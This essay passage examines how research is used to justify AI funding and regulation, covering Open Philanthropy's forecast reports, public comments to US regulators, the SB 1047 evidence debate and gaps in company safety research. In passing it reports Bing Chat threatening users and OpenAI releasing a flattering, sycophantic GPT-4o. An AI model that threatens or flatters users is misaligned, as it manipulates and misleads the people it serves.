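The most direct claim that commissioned reports affected a funder's grants comes from a critic. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the Cotra and Carlsmith reports represented the funder's outlook, and that this outlook would determine whether MIRI, the institute he co-founded, got money. He believes that both reports badly understated the danger and effectively controlled funding. If his memory is right, the reports had an important effect on grants and may have kept MIRI from getting some.

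People who knew the funder disputed this. One person replied to Yudkowsky that most of the funder's spending on AI safety seemed to target scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and posed more risk than the reports suggested, partly because staff thought they could help more in those scenarios. Another remembered thinking Carlsmith's low estimate was "silly at the time" and believed that most people working on the grants had higher estimates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post added that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

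Other statements by staff suggest that the reports did not bind anyone. Karnofsky wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10% or over 90%, which rules out Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, lukeprog wrote that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view, and described having held a much gloomier one since 2010. Open Philanthropy's budget also depended less on any one forecast because it favoured spreading grants among several plausible outlooks when extra money for any one of them had diminishing returns.

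All of this is testimony, mostly from memory and from people with a stake in the argument. The reports may have shaped some grants and not others, but no one in the dispute cited a grant, with its date and amount, that would have gone differently without Cotra's or Carlsmith's work. Similarly, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* claims that Cotra's report probably made policies worse but doesn't say which policies.

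### Close ties between author and funder

Close ties clearly helped people take up the ideas. Beckstead said he relied so heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports because he thought they were very good and was familiar with them. Cotra's colleagues could question her while she wrote, and Karnofsky could explain her work to a wider public. The contest's outside winners received money and an announcement, but there is no comparable sign that anyone at the funder built on their essays. The comparison is a little unfair because the staff reports were much larger projects.

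The worry is that the same closeness favours conclusions the funder can accept. In a comment on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critic argues that any bureaucracy can commission a long report with equations from a sincere author who will reach "a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy". A median of 2050 and a 5% risk fit that description fairly well. They justified a large AI programme, but did not make AI so urgent that the funder should abandon its work on global health and farm animals.

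However, both conclusions were milder than what many people around the funder apparently believed, so the authors were not simply repeating their colleagues' opinions. Both revised their figures towards greater urgency within about two years, while the funder still employed them. If the funder was rewarding comfortable answers, the reward was too weak to prevent these revisions. Staff may still have felt a subtler pressure to reach conclusions that respectable outsiders would accept.

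The same question applies to the outsiders who entered the contest. In the debate about the funder's past beliefs, Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to people who argued for later dates and lower risk. The winning titles largely support this, since none suggests that AI will come sooner or be more dangerous than the funder thought. But it is odd to say these conclusions suited an organisation that was spending heavily because it believed the opposite. The judges may have favoured disagreement that sounded moderate, or most of the 135 entrants may have argued for later dates and lower risk. Counting how many entries took each side, and how often each side won, would help to distinguish these explanations. For the staff reports, the equivalent evidence would be Open Philanthropy's internal notes on its AI grants from 2020 to 2022, if they record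 which dates and risks the grant-makers assumed.

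## Research cited to justify or postpone AI regulation

Open Philanthropy paid people to argue against its views on AI, but legislators and regulators receive such arguments without asking for them. Companies, universities and campaign groups send them research for and against new rules, as well as complaints that there is too little research to decide. Citing the research, or the lack of it, is symbolic use if the person doing so would have taken the same position anyway.

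### What commenters send to US regulators

Before making a rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Agencies also invite comments earlier, when they are only gathering information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence offered in such comments. They found 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

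These had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from organised campaigns, which left 2,664. About 80% of the short comments came from individuals, so the study mostly describes organisations.

A language model extracted the citations, and the team sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Compared with comments that people had annotated by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and roughly a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. This is accurate enough to compare groups, though not to rely on any single comment. Longer comments cite more, so the researchers estimated what each group would cite in a comment of typical length:

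| Commenter | Estimated citations per comment | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited about one research article for every six websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, perhaps because companies leave formal arguments to the associations that represent them. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not clearly differ between groups.

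Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator by burying it in technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. However, 38 of the 779 commenters they analysed made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own publications. The 38 were made up of 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups.

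The researchers then assigned each group a role from a scheme by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, a science arbiter answers factual questions, and an honest broker widens the range of options. They classed businesses and trade associations as issue advocates, and universities and government bodies as close to science arbiters. They classed civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cited more of every kind of source.

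This is the weakest part of the study. The researchers did not record which policies each comment supported, and a campaign group arguing for one ban is still an advocate even if it cites forty varied sources. Civil society organisations were also the largest group among the 38 heaviest self-citers. Tran and colleagues accept that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors.

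The study also covers only what regulators received. Many of the 40 cases never led to a rule, so the researchers had no outcomes to compare with the comments. They summarise work by Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, and Love argues they did so to build a record they could defend in court.

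*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the agency's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Within a single rulemaking, neither the number of comments on an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how the obligation changed. Environmental rules may differ from AI rules, but these results suggest that the number of comments an agency receives and its citations of them are weak evidence of why it decided as it did.

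### The argument against waiting for proof

People also cite a lack of research as a reason to postpone regulation. In 2024, critics of California's SB 1047 said there was too little evidence of catastrophic risk to justify the bill, and Governor Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed it. The publication Transformer noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time, many of them from people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all.

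*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much proof before acting makes the proof harder to get, mainly because the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause that other researchers could have learned from.

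Companies also have legal reasons not to write down what they know about their products' dangers. Lawyers commonly advise engineers to be careful about describing these dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may show the emails to a jury. A legislature that waits for written evidence of danger before regulating therefore rewards companies for not recording it.

Even when researchers are honest, their evidence can be lopsided, because they can measure whether a model insults people much more easily than its effects on a society. They also have no data on kinds of disaster that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

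Casper and colleagues compare the AI debate with earlier ones about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these remarks next to a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial and later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

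The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels relies on selective examples. Those cases are famous because the warnings were right, but people who warned of dangers that never appeared were also asked for more evidence. By 1965 researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths from lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody could point to deaths from an AI catastrophe. A company protecting its sales and a scientist who is genuinely unsure can ask for more evidence in the same words, so the resemblance doesn't show that any particular critic of SB 1047 was stalling.

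### Laws that would produce evidence

*Pitfalls* distinguishes between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to test a model and report the results. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these would supply the missing evidence.

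They list 15 such measures, including:

- national institutes that study AI risks and test models
- registration of frontier models with the government
- risk assessments by developers and by independent outsiders
- reports on how people use a model after its release, and on serious incidents
- documents on security, computing power and procedures for shutting a model down
- protection for whistleblowers
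- a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, a testing institute. California has since adopted several of the others through SB 53.

A simple calculation shows why the kind of rule matters. A rule is worth having if

p × e × H > C,

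where p is the probability of the harm, H is what the harm would cost, e is the share of that cost the rule would prevent, and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose the harm would cost 100 units. A ban that costs 20 and prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. A reporting rule that costs 0.5 and prevents 10% of the harm, by helping officials notice trouble sooner, is worthwhile at anything above 5%. These numbers are invented, but a cheap rule generally needs less proof.

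A reporting rule prevents harm only if someone acts on the reports. If nobody does, e in the same formula is zero and the rule isn't worth even a small cost. Casper and colleagues may be right that the cost of some unnecessary paperwork is negligible, but their argument doesn't account for this possibility.

### The argument for a high standard of proof

Five days before Newsom's veto, 17 researchers published the best-known statement of the other side, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

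They gave the computing thresholds in American and European policies as an example, because they saw no solid evidence for the numbers chosen. A badly set threshold burdens developers of harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, but think it is good enough for deciding who must file a report.

Weak evidence can also make regulatory capture easier. A regulator that knows little about AI has to rely on the companies that build it, which can propose standards that suit themselves or are too expensive for smaller rivals. Tran and colleagues cite research suggesting that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. This is a good argument for caution about detailed rules but a poor one for waiting, because a regulator that waits without collecting evidence will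 depend on the companies just as much later.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, arguing that estimates of the probability of an AGI disaster are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. If they are right, figures like Carlsmith's should carry no weight in legislation. Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks compared with other computer systems.

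*Pitfalls* points out that five of the statement's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the statement did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. The five included Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose that month to co-lead California's expert report. These ties don't refute the argument, and Li's group later recommended more regulation than Newsom signed. But legislators who read the statement as neutral scientific advice should have been told about the ties.

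### Where the two sides agree

The two sides were closer than their slogans suggested. The 2024 statement already asked for more transparency, monitoring of harm after release and perhaps a registry of powerful models. In July 2025 all 17 of its authors, joined by the other two leaders of California's expert report and one of its lead writers, published a longer version in *Science*. They now argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence, and they recommended incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. They also warned that tobacco and oil companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduced the paper to a wider audience.

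Both sides support most of the process rules, as Bommasani and colleagues had a month earlier in California's expert report. Both also accept that governments sometimes have to act before the evidence is complete. They still disagree about how much proof a government needs for substantive rules, such as requiring a licence to train a model or banning the release of one.

Process rules that produce evidence, such as outside audits, do not always become law even when researchers agree on them. California's legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

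Amy Orben and Nathan Matias have proposed a system of "minimum viable evidence" for digital technology, according to the University of Cambridge. Authorities would need less evidence to try a remedy if a company had obstructed independent research or hidden its own safety tests. Panels of experts or members of the public could set the thresholds. Companies would then gain less by withholding evidence, but someone would have to judge whether a company had obstructed research or had good reasons to protect its data.

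Outsiders also can't always check the evidence that governments collect. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, with no outside validation. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing such tests in full could help attackers. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres could assess the standards, since they already work with the agencies involved and don't depend on developers' money. Without such a check, officials could cite secret results to justify almost any decision.

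### What companies choose to study

Companies influence the evidence before anyone cites it, by deciding what to research and publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

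The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Their safety work was also very influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for it than any of the six universities. The researchers then searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use. To avoid double counting, they divided each paper between the institutions of its authors:

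| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and related behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Together, the high-risk subjects in the search accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap on sycophancy mattered a month after the sample ended, when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without having tested for sycophancy.

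Strauss and colleagues blame these research gaps on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts distant catastrophes ahead of present harm. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products mislead patients or manipulate customers, but universities, which don't sell chatbots, neglected these subjects almost as much. Universities may lack the data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. The study's keyword search will also have missed papers that used other terms, and its sample excludes system cards and unpublished company research. The study is therefore good evidence of gaps in the public record but weaker evidence of why they exist.

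Someone mainly worried about AI escaping human control would welcome the companies' emphasis on alignment, but tests before release can't replace records of what models do afterwards. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics receive limited samples of these records, that accredited auditors have fuller access, and that regulators be able to demand whatever they need.

These findings also complicate the study of public comments. If a university cites an OpenAI paper in its comment, Tran and colleagues count it as research supplied by a university. Companies can therefore cite very little while their research reaches regulators through other groups' comments. Some of that research is excellent, so this isn't necessarily harmful, but a regulator with a hundred comments from independent groups may still be reading evidence on the subjects that a few companies chose to study.

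### A test for symbolic use

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), the political scientist Christina Boswell suggests ways to tell how an organisation is using research. She divides symbolic use into two kinds. In legitimising use, an organisation wants to look well informed, so it matters more that the research exists than what it found. In substantiating use, the organisation picks out findings that support a policy it already prefers. If the use is instrumental, decision-makers should take a close interest in the content, and the research should fit the choices they face.

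Publicity can also indicate whether research changed a decision or was only cited to justify it. Boswell (2014) points out in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms* that governments advertise research that makes them look credible, but gain little by announcing that a study changed their minds. Publicity is a less reliable clue for AI companies. OpenAI made itself look good by publicising its quick repair of ChatGPT Agent, but it had really made the repair.

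One way to test whether research changed a decision is to ask whether the decision came first. Newsom's 2026 order to his experts, for example, had already named the independent testing that they went on to recommend. But an earlier decision may be provisional, so research can still change it. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and cancelled the launch after its tests.

Another question is whether the decision-maker ignored findings that pointed the other way. Love's work on federal agencies shows that citing those findings isn't enough; the decision-maker also needs to give a reason for rejecting them that addresses their substance. Ignoring a finding isn't conclusive either. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but it seems to have genuinely relied on its test with users, so it used that evidence instrumentally even though the evidence was misleading.

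When a minister cites a study, the most important question is whether any result would have changed the decision. If none would have, the use is symbolic. A single study's failure to change the minister's mind proves little, because a reasonable person who already has strong evidence should not move far for a weak new study. Outsiders can rarely establish afterwards whether a different result would have mattered, so it is much better to ask beforehand. Both supporters of a bill and those who oppose it for lack of evidence should be able to describe a finding that would change their position.

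In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers draw up a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model with a certain dangerous ability, to suitable policies. People who disagree about whether that ability will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. A government that adopted such a blueprint would find it harder to ask for another study once the ability had appeared.

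When people say evidence is missing, their response to proposals for producing it is also revealing. A company that calls the risks unproven but opposes outside tests may honestly object to the cost or the risk of leaks. If so, it should be willing to accept a cheaper or more secure version. If it rejects every version, the lack of evidence is probably not its real objection.
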